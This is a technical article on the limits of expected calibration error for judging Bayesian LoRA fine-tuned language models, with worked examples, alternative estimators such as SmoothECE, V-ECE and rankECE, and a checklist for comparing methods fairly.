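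The pattern is similar on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions. With Llama-2-7B, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB have ECEs of 3.5 and 3.8 points, within the range of 3.2 to 4.9 for a perfectly calibrated model. The method of Lin and colleagues has an ECE of 5.7, about 2 points higher. Even for a calibrated model, the standard deviation of a single ECE is about 1.1 points. Comparing two methods on the same questions helps, because a set of unusually hard questions raises both ECEs. If their random errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two ECEs has the same standard deviation as each ECE alone. A difference of 2 points would then be suggestive, unlike a difference of 1 point.

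On MMLU engineering, ECEs are mostly above 12 points, so the upward bias matters less than the variation between test sets. The test has only 145 questions, all on electrical engineering, and the models get about 40% of them right. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The 1.9-point difference between BLoB and Lin and colleagues' method could therefore easily be due to chance. These questions get a quarter of the weight in an average over the four MMLU subjects, so they alone contribute a standard deviation of about 1 point to that average.

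Averaging over datasets reduces the random variation. For the six familiar datasets, the average ECE of a well-calibrated method has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so Laplace-LoRA (4.8), the method of Lin and colleagues (5.0) and BLoB (5.1) are effectively tied. Temperature scaling's average of 6.4 is more likely to reflect a real disadvantage, although most of the gap comes from WinoGrande-small. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because ECE is biased upward on every dataset.

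### Why don't repeated training runs measure this error?

Papers usually report a standard deviation over several training runs with different random seeds. A seed can change the initial adapter weights, the order of the training questions and the random weight draws at test time, but every run uses the same test questions. If these happen to include more hard questions than usual, every run has a higher ECE, and the standard deviation over seeds doesn't show it.

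Ignoring any interaction between the two, the variance of an ECE averaged over $k$ training runs is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k} + \sigma_{\text{questions}}^2.$$

More runs reduce only the first term. To estimate the second, a researcher needs different questions, or has to resample the existing ones.

The five-seed study of Qwen3-14B on ARC-Easy by Lin and colleagues shows how different the two terms can be. They reported an ECE of 0.82 ± 0.06 points and concluded that their method's calibration gains over other LoRA methods are "statistically meaningful" and don't depend on the seed. Four of the five runs had the same accuracy, 94.57% (2,247 of 2,376 questions), and the fifth was within one question of that.

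A new set of 2,376 questions would change the results much more than a new seed would. The standard deviation of accuracy is about 0.46 points between such sets and 0.01 between seeds. For ECE, suppose a perfectly calibrated model has the same accuracy, puts 87% of its answers in the top bin and spreads the rest over the next seven. Its ECE would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points between test sets, four times the reported 0.06.

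The same calculation gives this perfect model an expected ECE of about 0.9 points. The reported 0.82 is therefore as low as one could expect on this test, and a better-calibrated model would probably not score lower. This is a good result for the method, but the seed study includes no other methods, so it can't show an improvement over them.

Lin and colleagues do compare methods with the same base model on two other datasets. ECE falls from 4.30 points with standard LoRA to 3.30 with their method on ARC-Challenge, and from 5.04 to 3.40 on OpenBookQA. The variation between test sets is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points for ARC-Challenge and 0.7 to 1.4 for OpenBookQA, so neither improvement is clear on its own. NLL also falls, from 0.43 to 0.27 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.39 to 0.31 on OpenBookQA, and binning can't explain these drops because NLL is computed without bins.

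## What can a low ECE hide, even when it is measured exactly?

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or if it is 15 points overconfident in one subject and 15 points underconfident in another. Measuring ECE on more test questions would not reveal either problem, because ECE pools all answers with similar confidence and uses only the probability of the chosen option.

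### The same confidence for every answer

Replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy brings ECE to zero without changing the model's answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that readers can't detect this trick when a paper reports only accuracy and ECE, and cites work on data augmentation and on ensembles that reports only these and closely related measures.

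The Brier score does expose the trick. For this purpose, take the version that compares one confidence with the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group the answers by confidence. Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of all answers, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is $a$. The Brier score is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

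Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the groups differ from the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates answers that are likely to be correct from those that are not. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

As an example of how the terms work, three models each get 70 of 100 questions right. The second and third sort the questions into the same two groups of 50, and get 45 right in one group and 25 in the other.

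| Confidence | ECE (points) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 90% on 50, 50% on 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.170 |
| 95% on 50, 65% on 50 | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.183 |

The third model is overconfident in both groups but has a better Brier score than the first. It is also more useful, for example to a hospital that reviews every answer with confidence below 80%. The hospital would have to review all 100 of the first model's answers, but only 50 of the second's or third's, and the 50 it doesn't review would contain only five mistakes.

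Berta and colleagues similarly split the average of any proper loss into a calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. ECE corresponds only to the calibration error.

A model that gives every question the same confidence can even score better than one that reports its true confidence, because random error in a finite test raises the ECE more when confidences vary. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that forecasting the base rate gives a lower error than truthful forecasts on all previously known calibration measures. Suppose we measure an accuracy of about 70% on 1,000 validation questions and use that figure as the confidence for each of 1,000 test questions. The expected ECE is about 1.6 points, lower than most of the values in the Bayesian LoRA tables.

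### Two disagreements between ECE and NLL

We can compare real results with those of a model whose confidence is constant. If a model answers two-option questions correctly with probability $a$ and always has confidence $a$, its NLL is $-a \ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. The last column below gives this NLL for the accuracies that Lin and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B on WinoGrande-small.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL | NLL at constant confidence |
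|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 67.0 | 12.8 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Laplace, all layers | 66.9 | 7.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| BLoB | 69.1 | 9.35 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Lin and colleagues | 70.9 | 4.9 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lin and colleagues, retuned | 72.9 | 2.7 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

With its original settings, their method has the best ECE of the nine methods in their main comparison but a worse NLL than BLoB or a coin flip (0.693). Each of the nine would have a better NLL if it kept its answers but gave them all the same confidence, although the difference is small for BLoB.

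A few wrong answers with extreme confidence could explain the disagreement. Suppose 3% of the answers, about 38 of the 1,267, are wrong and have a confidence of 99.99%. Each has an NLL of 9.2, so they add 0.28 to the average. If the other 97% are perfectly calibrated and have an average NLL of 0.53, the overall average is 0.79. But the 38 answers add only about 3 points to ECE, because each can add at most 1/1,267.

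If the ECE and NLL come from the same probabilities, some confidences apparently must be extreme. With an accuracy of 70.9% and an ECE of 4.9 points, the NLL could be at most about 0.7 if no confidence were above 93.3%, where the top bin starts.

One reason to doubt this explanation is that label smoothing and averaging over tokens both work against extreme probabilities. Another is that the predictions are averages over four draws, so all four would have to be almost certain of the same wrong option. The NLL could also be high because it is averaged over single draws, as in the training loss, while the ECE uses the averaged predictions. Lin and colleagues don't show how the confidences are distributed, so the cause is unclear from the paper. A learning rate about a fifth as large reduced the NLL to 0.55, so the high value isn't inherent in the method.

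On WinoGrande-medium, retuning improved accuracy and NLL but made ECE worse. Lin and colleagues list the settings from their search that no other setting beat on all three metrics. They chose the setting in the third row below.

| Settings | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL | NLL at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Search, lowest ECE | 73.4 | 3.7 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
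| Search, chosen | 76.3 | 7.9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Search, intermediate | 76.8 | 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Search, highest accuracy | 77.5 | 12.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Someone who selected settings by ECE alone would have kept the original ones, which have the worst NLL in the table. (That NLL varies a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11.)

ECE and NLL can disagree here because a moderate calibration gap adds little to NLL. If the retuned model were overconfident by 7.9 points on every answer, correcting this would lower its NLL by only about 0.02. The higher ECE reflects a real fault that temperature scaling might fix, but the model is still better than before. On ARC-Challenge, by contrast, retuning lowered ECE but raised NLL from 0.77 to 0.86, although the later figures apparently come from a smaller test set.

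### How probability is spread over the other options

Top-answer ECE ignores the probabilities of every option except the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its answer 70% and a plausible alternative 28%. Moving the 28% to an absurd option changes neither accuracy nor ECE. *JUCAL* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the top probability is set to the model's overall accuracy and the remaining options get random smaller probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) analyses a similar transformation and concludes that it is perfect according to ECE and accuracy, but the wrong choice if the whole prediction matters. The whole prediction would matter to a doctor deciding which diagnosis to test for next.

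Two stricter definitions cover all the options. Write $f_i(X)$ for the probability that the model gives to option $i$. A model has classwise calibration if, for every option $i$ and every probability $q$,

$$P(Y = i \mid f_i(X) = q) = q.$$

It has full calibration if the same holds for the whole list of probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$:

$$P(Y = i \mid f(X) = p) = p_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

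Wang gives the formula for classwise ECE. It sorts the probabilities of each option into bins separately, computes an ECE for each option and takes the average over the $K$ options:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,i}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_i(B_{m,i}) - \text{conf}_i(B_{m,i})\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is the share of questions in the bin for which option $i$ is right, and $\text{conf}_i$ is its average probability. Suppose a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% on every question, but the options are right 60%, 0%, 20% and 20% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is zero. The gaps for the four options are 0, 20, 10 and 10 points, which average to a classwise ECE of 10 points.

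Classwise calibration doesn't guarantee full calibration. The following model has three options and produces six lists of probabilities equally often.

| Probabilities of A, B, C (%) | How often A, B, C are right (%) |
|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 60, 40, 0 |
| 10, 60, 30 | 0, 60, 40 |
| 30, 10, 60 | 40, 0, 60 |
| 60, 10, 30 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 30, 60, 10 | 20, 60, 20 |
| 10, 30, 60 | 20, 20, 60 |

The top answer always has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. When A has a probability of 30%, it is right 40% of the time on one list and 20% on another, which averages to 30%. The averages also match the stated probabilities for the other letters and probability values. Both top-answer ECE and classwise ECE are therefore zero, but none of the six lists gives the correct probabilities.

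Full calibration is hard to measure with bins because there are so many possible lists of probabilities. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of 10%, a four-option question has 286 possible lists, about one for each of the 299 questions in the ARC-Challenge validation set. Berta and colleagues say researchers commonly measure calibration only for the top answer because the number of possible lists grows so rapidly.

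Top-answer ECE can also hide errors on two-option questions. If a model is overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers B, the errors can cancel because both kinds of answer go into the same bins.

### Errors that cancel between subjects

The same cancellation can happen between any two groups of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions and 100 history questions, always with 80% confidence. It gets 65 of the mathematics questions and 95 of the history questions right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 15 points in each subject. Narrower bins wouldn't help, because all the confidences are identical.

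Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, argue that good calibration over a broad set of questions often hides miscalibration within narrower groups. They trained a model to predict a separate correction for each group from a few unlabelled examples. For Google's PaLM 2-Large on MMLU, this gave a calibration error 16% lower than temperature scaling did, which suggests that a single correction for all subjects left some miscalibration within individual subjects.

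Miscalibration in small groups is especially easy to miss. If a model is overconfident by 30 points on 5% of its answers, those answers can add at most 1.5 points to its overall ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. A doctor shouldn't rely on it for those patients. Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups.

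If we compute ECE separately for each subject with the same bins, the average weighted by number of questions is at least as large as the ECE of the pooled questions. The "health" result in the distribution-shift tests, for example, pools MMLU questions on anatomy, nutrition, virology and other subjects, so the average error within these subjects may be larger than the pooled result. The separate ECEs have more finite-sample bias, however, so some of the increase from splitting a test set would be noise.

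Even perfect calibration doesn't determine a single correct probability for a question. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%. It rains on 60% of the days to which the first gives 60% and on 30% of the days to which the second gives 30%, but these are different sets of days.

### No direction and no costs

Because ECE takes absolute values, an ECE of 10 points can mean overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. In practice, overconfidence lets mistakes through without review, while underconfidence leads to unnecessary reviews. The published figures don't show which of the two caused the rise in ECE on WinoGrande-medium.

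*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) removes the absolute values from ECE to obtain a signed version. This equals accuracy minus average confidence, so it is negative for an overconfident model. It can be zero for a miscalibrated model if overconfidence on some predictions cancels underconfidence on others. In the paper's tests of Bayesian methods, its absolute value was usually very close to ordinary ECE, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

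ECE also gives a 10-point gap the same weight at every confidence level, whatever decisions depend on it. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and catches every mistake, while an unreviewed mistake costs 10. Reviewing an answer then lowers the expected cost if the answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. A 10-point gap therefore affects the decision only when the stated confidence and the actual chance of being right fall on opposite sides of 90%.

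| | Accuracy at 95% confidence | Accuracy at 60% confidence | ECE (points) | Extra cost per 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 60% | 5 | 50 |
| Model Y | 95% | 50% | 5 | 0 |

Users of model X skip reviewing 100 answers, 15 of which are wrong. Those mistakes cost 150 units, while reviewing all 100 answers would have cost 100. Model Y's calibration error doesn't affect its users' decisions, because an answer needs review whether its chance of being right is 50% or 60%.

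*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues that we can't tell whether an ECE of 10 is a problem, because ECE doesn't measure how much recalibration would improve the predictions. The Brier decomposition shows how much this improvement can vary at the same ECE. If every answer has a gap of 10 points, perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score by 0.01. If a fifth of the answers have a gap of 50 points and the rest have none, ECE is still 10, but perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score by 0.05.

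### Tiny changes can produce large jumps

The exact, unbinned calibration error can change abruptly when the predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example with two equally frequent cases, *a* and *b*. The right answer is always no for *a* and always yes for *b*. A model that gives yes a probability of 50% in both cases is perfectly calibrated, because yes is right half the time. If the probabilities shift by just 0.1 points, to 49.9% for *a* and 50.1% for *b*, each probability belongs to only one case. Each then differs from the actual frequency of yes by 49.9 points, so ECE rises from zero to 49.9 points.

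Whether binning hides the jump depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the two probabilities fall into the same middle bin and the measured error is zero. With an even number, the boundary at 50% puts them in different bins, and the measured error is about 50 percentage points.

The example above uses the probability of yes, but top-answer ECE has the same problem. Suppose a model has 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time. If its confidence rises to 75.01% on the right answers and falls to 74.99% on the wrong ones, its exact ECE rises from zero to about 37.5 points. Binned ECE would still be close to zero with 15 bins, but about 37.5 points with 20.

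Błasiok and colleagues propose a different reference point, the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the 75% example, this distance is at most 0.01 points. They prove that ECE is never smaller than this distance, so a model with a low exact ECE is close to calibrated. A model with a high ECE can also be close to calibrated, and they warn that ECE is likely to greatly overstate the distance for a neural network that gives almost every input a different probability.

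Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that, with finitely many possible inputs, ECE jumps only when the model gives exactly the same probability to at least two of them. Models with such ties make up a negligible share of all possible models. This offers limited reassurance, because even the smallest change that breaks the tie in the two-case example leaves ECE near 50 points. They also show that, with a continuous range of inputs, jumps can occur without any ties of positive probability.

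Their experiments are better evidence that the problem is rare in practice. When they added noise to the logits of image classifiers, which removes the jumps, the error was nearly identical to ordinary binned ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This suggests that typical binned results don't depend on tiny differences in confidence, although the experiments didn't include language models.

### When is ECE enough?

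ECE is easy to interpret. An ECE of 30.8 points for standard LoRA on WinoGrande-small means confidence and accuracy differ by about 31 points on average. The corresponding NLL of 2.75 is clearly bad, but a reader can't work out from it how far to trust an answer with 95% confidence.

ECE also isolates calibration, whereas a high Brier score or NLL may only reflect questions that the model can't answer well. If two models have an ECE near zero but different Brier scores, recalibration won't close the gap. The model with the worse score needs to become more accurate or better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

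A low true calibration error also has practical value. Gopalan and Hu prove that when predictions are perfectly calibrated, people who base a decision only on those predictions can do no better than to treat them as correct. For imperfectly calibrated predictions of a yes/no outcome, such as whether an answer is right, they bound the loss from trusting the predictions. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss in the worst decision problem is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE, so an ECE of 5 points gives a loss between 0.0025 and 0.10. This loss is measured against the best use of the same predictions. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a constant confidence of 70% therefore has no such loss, even though it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to review.

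Ferrer (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argues that calibration measures should not be used to judge the quality of a model's probabilities, and recommends proper scoring rules instead. Ferrer still considers calibration measures useful for diagnosing problems during development. *JUCAL* also criticizes ECE, but accepts that very high values indicate inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

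A large binned ECE on a large enough test set usually means that the model is miscalibrated. Cancellation between groups and constant confidence can make ECE too low, but they can't give a calibrated model an ECE of 30 points. ECE can therefore show that standard LoRA is badly overconfident on small datasets, or that a temperature fitted on school science leaves large calibration errors on law. If two corrected models have ECEs of 3 and 5 points, however, ECE alone can't show which is better, because confidence scores from the model with the higher ECE may better separate right answers from wrong ones.

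## Which measures correct or complement ECE, and how should methods be compared?

Better estimators can remove much of the error that bins and small test sets add to ECE, but they still measure only calibration. A comparison of methods also needs a proper scoring rule, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a confidence interval for the difference between methods on the same questions. With a few hundred questions, accuracy minus average confidence, which needs no bins, is often easier to estimate than any version of ECE.

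### Equal-mass bins and the debiased estimator

Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins for every binned estimator they tested. But these bins don't remove the upward bias, and opposite errors can still cancel within a bin.

The debiased estimator removes most of the bias by subtracting an estimate of it. It works with squared gaps. Suppose bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers, a share $w_m$ of the total, with average confidence $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$. Random error raises the expected squared gap by the variance of $a_m$, which the answers themselves can estimate:

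$$\sum_m w_m\left[(a_m - c_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

The example in the first section has ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, with three right in each group. The squared gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0, and the correction is 0.24/4 = 0.06 in both bins. The debiased estimate is 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.06) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.06) = −0.015, which one reports as zero. The uncorrected ECE was 15 points, but with so few answers the debiased estimate provides no evidence of miscalibration.

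Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, so in general it can't be estimated without bias. Berta and colleagues show this with a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50%, when the true probability is $\theta$. The expected value of any estimator computed from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$. The true error, $|\theta - 1/2|$, has a corner at 1/2, so it isn't a polynomial and no estimator is unbiased for every $\theta$. The squared error, $(\theta - 1/2)^2$, is a polynomial of degree 2, so two outcomes are enough to estimate it without bias.

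The debiased estimator can still miss errors that cancel within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues compared it in simulations with their own method, which chooses the number of bins automatically. The debiased estimator had less bias when the model was perfectly calibrated, but with realistic miscalibration, their method's average absolute bias was about 31% lower.

### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE (2024) replaces bins with a smooth curve. Write $f_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $Y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The method places each residual $Y_i - f_i$ at position $f_i$ on a line from 0 to 1, spreads it out with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, adds up the curves and integrates the absolute value of the total:

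$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\int_0^1 \Bigl|\sum_i K_\sigma(t - f_i)\,(Y_i - f_i)\Bigr|\,dt.$$

With a wider curve, more residuals cancel, which lowers the result. The method uses the width $\sigma$ that equals the result it produces, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

SmoothECE avoids the jumps described earlier. In the example with probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1%, exact ECE is 49.9 points, but SmoothECE is only about 2 points because the two probabilities are so close that smoothing makes their residuals almost cancel. SmoothECE is still biased upward because it takes an absolute value of noisy residuals.

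### V-ECE

V-ECE estimates calibration error on answers that played no part in fitting the correction. Berta and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Split the test answers at random into five folds.
2. For each fold, use the other four to fit a recalibration function $g$, which predicts from a model's confidence how often it is right.
3. For each answer in the held-out fold, check whether $g$ lies above or below the model's confidence. If it lies below, record $f_i - Y_i$. If it lies above, record $Y_i - f_i$.
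4. Average these values over all the answers, and replace a negative average with zero.

As a formula, before the last replacement,

$$\text{V-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{sign}\bigl(g(f_i) - f_i\bigr)\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a model is right on 60% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. If $g$ correctly predicts that their accuracy is below 90%, each right answer contributes −0.1 and each wrong one 0.9. The average is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.30, which is the true gap. The average is the same whether $g$ predicts 85% or 40%, because all that matters is whether the prediction is above or below 90%. If $g$ wrongly predicted 95%, the average would be −0.30. Mistakes in $g$ can therefore only lower the expected result, so V-ECE is a lower bound on average, except that replacing negative values with zero raises it slightly.

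For squared error, V-ECE is the Brier score of the original confidences minus that of the recalibrated ones, both on held-out answers. This difference directly measures how much recalibration would improve the predictions. But $g$ must now predict the accuracy itself, not just whether the confidence is too high or too low, so the estimate falls further below the true value. The default $g$ first fits a temperature, then corrects the remaining miscalibration with small decision trees. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 two-class predictions on a laptop.

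To test estimators against a known truth, Berta and colleagues used 176 binary classifiers trained on tabular data. For each classifier, they fitted a curve to how often its predictions came true, treated that curve as exact, and drew new outcomes from it three times. The table is drawn from their detailed results. The last column shows how well each estimator ranked eight models on the same dataset, where 1 is the correct order.

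| Error | Estimator | Median estimate ÷ truth | Estimates above truth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Absolute | 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Absolute | SmoothECE | 1.43 | 87% | 0.78 |
| Absolute | V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.66 |
| Squared | 15 equal-width bins | 2.54 | 94% | 0.65 |
| Squared | Debiased | 0.97 | 45% | 0.62 |
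| Squared | V-ECE | 0.48 | 16% | 0.70 |

V-ECE comes closest to the true absolute error, but ordinary ECE ranks the models better. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking. Bayesian fine-tuning methods may not share the same overestimate, because one may spread its confidences widely while another keeps them close together. For squared error, the article's main text reports that V-ECE is significantly better than the debiased estimator, but the detailed table shows no significant difference. The debiased estimator is much simpler to compute.

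V-ECE has its clearest advantage when there are more than two options, because it can measure errors in the whole list of probabilities, which bins can't do in practice. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, it recovered a median of 70% of the true absolute error, while an older kernel method typically gave 2.3 times the true value. None of these classifiers was a language model, and the smallest test set had 915 examples, so how V-ECE would perform on 299 multiple-choice questions is unknown.

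### rankECE

rankECE compares each answer with its neighbour in order of confidence. Sort the answers so that $f_{(1)} \le f_{(2)} \le \dots \le f_{(n)}$, multiply each residual by the next one, and average:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)} - f_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - f_{(i+1)}\bigr).$$

If accuracy differs from confidence by $g$ at some confidence level, the residuals there average $g$, and the product of two independent residuals averages $g^2$. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so the sum of the products of their residuals approximates the squared calibration error. For a calibrated model, these products average zero.

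For example, four answers with confidences of 70% (right), 80% (wrong), 90% (wrong) and 95% (right) have residuals of 0.30, −0.80, −0.90 and 0.05. The products of neighboring residuals are −0.24, 0.72 and −0.045. Their sum divided by four is 0.109, and the square root of that is 0.33, or 33 percentage points. The value is high because the two confident mistakes are next to each other.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. rankECE needs no bins, so it can detect errors that alternate rapidly. In one of their constructions, the gap switches between +20 and −20 points 25 times over with the settings they plot. Ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of the true squared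 error of 0.04, while the expected rankECE on 10,000 answers is at least 0.038. A language model's calibration curve is unlikely to alternate this rapidly.

They also tested four older sentiment classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa models, on 50,000 Amazon reviews. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, repeated each draw 100 times, and compared the average estimates with a debiased binned estimate from all 50,000. rankECE came much closer to this reference than plain binned estimates did, and the quality of the plain estimates depended strongly on the number of bins. But the plain estimates weren't corrected for bias, so this doesn't show that rankECE beats the debiased estimator.

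An average over 100 samples also does not show how noisy a single result is. For a calibrated model, a single right-or-wrong outcome has variance $s^2$, which is 0.16 at 80% confidence. The limit theorem of Chatterjee and Barber gives rankECE a standard deviation of about $s^2/\sqrt{n}$. A similar calculation for the debiased estimator with $B$ equally filled bins gives $s^2\sqrt{2B}/n$. With $s^2 = 0.16$, 299 questions and 12 bins, the standard deviations are 0.0093 and 0.0026, the squares of 9.6 and 5.1 points. rankECE is noisier because it uses only neighbouring pairs, whereas the debiased estimator uses every pair within a bin.

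The same theorem provides a test for perfect calibration. The test divides rankECE by its estimated standard deviation and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. In simulations, it detected miscalibration about as often as a much slower kernel-based test. If a model answered 299 questions at around 80% confidence and was 12 points overconfident on every answer, the test would detect this only about half the time. Accuracy minus average confidence would almost always reveal it, because the standard deviation of that difference is 2.3 points in this case.

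### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can disagree

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which none of these corrections does. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

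Suppose two models each answer the same ten two-option questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 60% to the other five, three of which are right. Model B assigns 95% confidence to five answers, all of which are right, and 70% to the other five, two of which are right.

Model A has no gap between confidence and accuracy in either group, so its ECE is zero. Model B's gaps are 5 and 30 points, which average to an ECE of 17.5 points. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between each confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. It averages 0.16 and 0.24 in A's two groups, and 0.0025 and 0.33 in B's. AUROC compares the confidences in every pair of a right and a wrong answer, counting each tie as half. Each model has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 of A's pairs and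 ties in 10, so A's AUROC is (8 + 5)/21. It has the higher confidence in 15 of B's pairs and ties in 6, so B's AUROC is (15 + 3)/21.

| | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 17.5 | 0.166 | 0.86 |
| Model B at temperature 0.5 | 22.4 | 0.219 | 0.86 |

ECE ranks A first, while the Brier score and AUROC rank B first. In the last row, a temperature of 0.5 makes B more overconfident, with confidences of 99.7% and 84.5%. The Brier score now ranks A first, but AUROC doesn't change because B's answers stay in the same order.

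AUROC therefore can't show whether to trust a stated 90%, but it helps to identify a model worth recalibrating. If these proportions held in a large test, perfect recalibration would lower B's Brier score to 0.12 but wouldn't improve A's. Because the Brier score and NLL depend on both calibration and separation, a change in either score doesn't show whether calibration, separation or accuracy improved. Reporting both scores before and after fitting a temperature would help by showing how much of the loss this simple correction removes.

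Temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged on two-option questions, but not always on four-option ones. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 49%, 0.5% and 0.5% to the options of one question, and 48%, 18%, 17% and 17% to those of another. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 51% and 72%, which reverses the ranking of the two answers and can change AUROC.

AUROC can also fall when a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 70 answers, of which 60 are right, and 50% confidence to another 30, of which 10 are right. Its AUROC is 0.76. If further training corrects the 20 wrong answers at 50% confidence and leaves all other answers and every confidence score unchanged, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but AUROC drops to 0.33 because all the remaining mistakes have 90% confidence.

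A risk-coverage curve avoids this problem. It shows the error rate among the remaining answers as a system discards its least confident ones. In the last example, keeping the 70 most confident answers gives an error rate of 14% before and after the extra training. Keeping all 100 gives 30% before and 10% after, so the curve shows an improvement. For the ten-question models, keeping half the answers gives an error rate of 20% for A and 0% for B. Like AUROC, the curve does not measure the level of confidence.

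### Showing the direction of the error

Seligmann and colleagues always report their signed calibration error, accuracy minus average confidence, alongside ordinary ECE. The signed error doesn't depend on the bins, and it is an unbiased estimate because it takes no absolute value. It also has an ordinary confidence interval.

Berta and colleagues instead divide calibration error into two parts that can't cancel each other. One is the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, counting zero wherever it doesn't. The other is the same average for underconfidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, while the other half have 60% confidence and are always right. The overconfident part is 15 points and the underconfident part is 20. ECE is their sum, 35 points, and signed error is their difference, +5. In simulated data with equal amounts of overconfidence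 and underconfidence, V-ECE divided the total error about evenly between the two parts.

### A fair comparison of methods

Published papers support some of the steps below. The others are inferences from the problems in earlier comparisons.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use tasks that fine-tuning clearly improves | Samplawski and colleagues |
| Use the same questions, confidence read-out and marking for all methods | Inference |
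| Use the same N for all sampling methods, and report time and memory | Samplawski and colleagues |
| Also compare at equal computing time | Inference |
| Include standard LoRA with a fitted temperature | Samplawski and colleagues |
| Fit a temperature to every other method too | Inference |
| Include equal probabilities for all options as a baseline | Inference |
| Use equal-mass bins, preferably with a bias correction | Roelofs and colleagues |
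| Report signed error next to ECE | Seligmann and colleagues |
| Average several training runs | Samplawski and colleagues, who use four |
| Repeat the weight draws with the adapter fixed | Inference |
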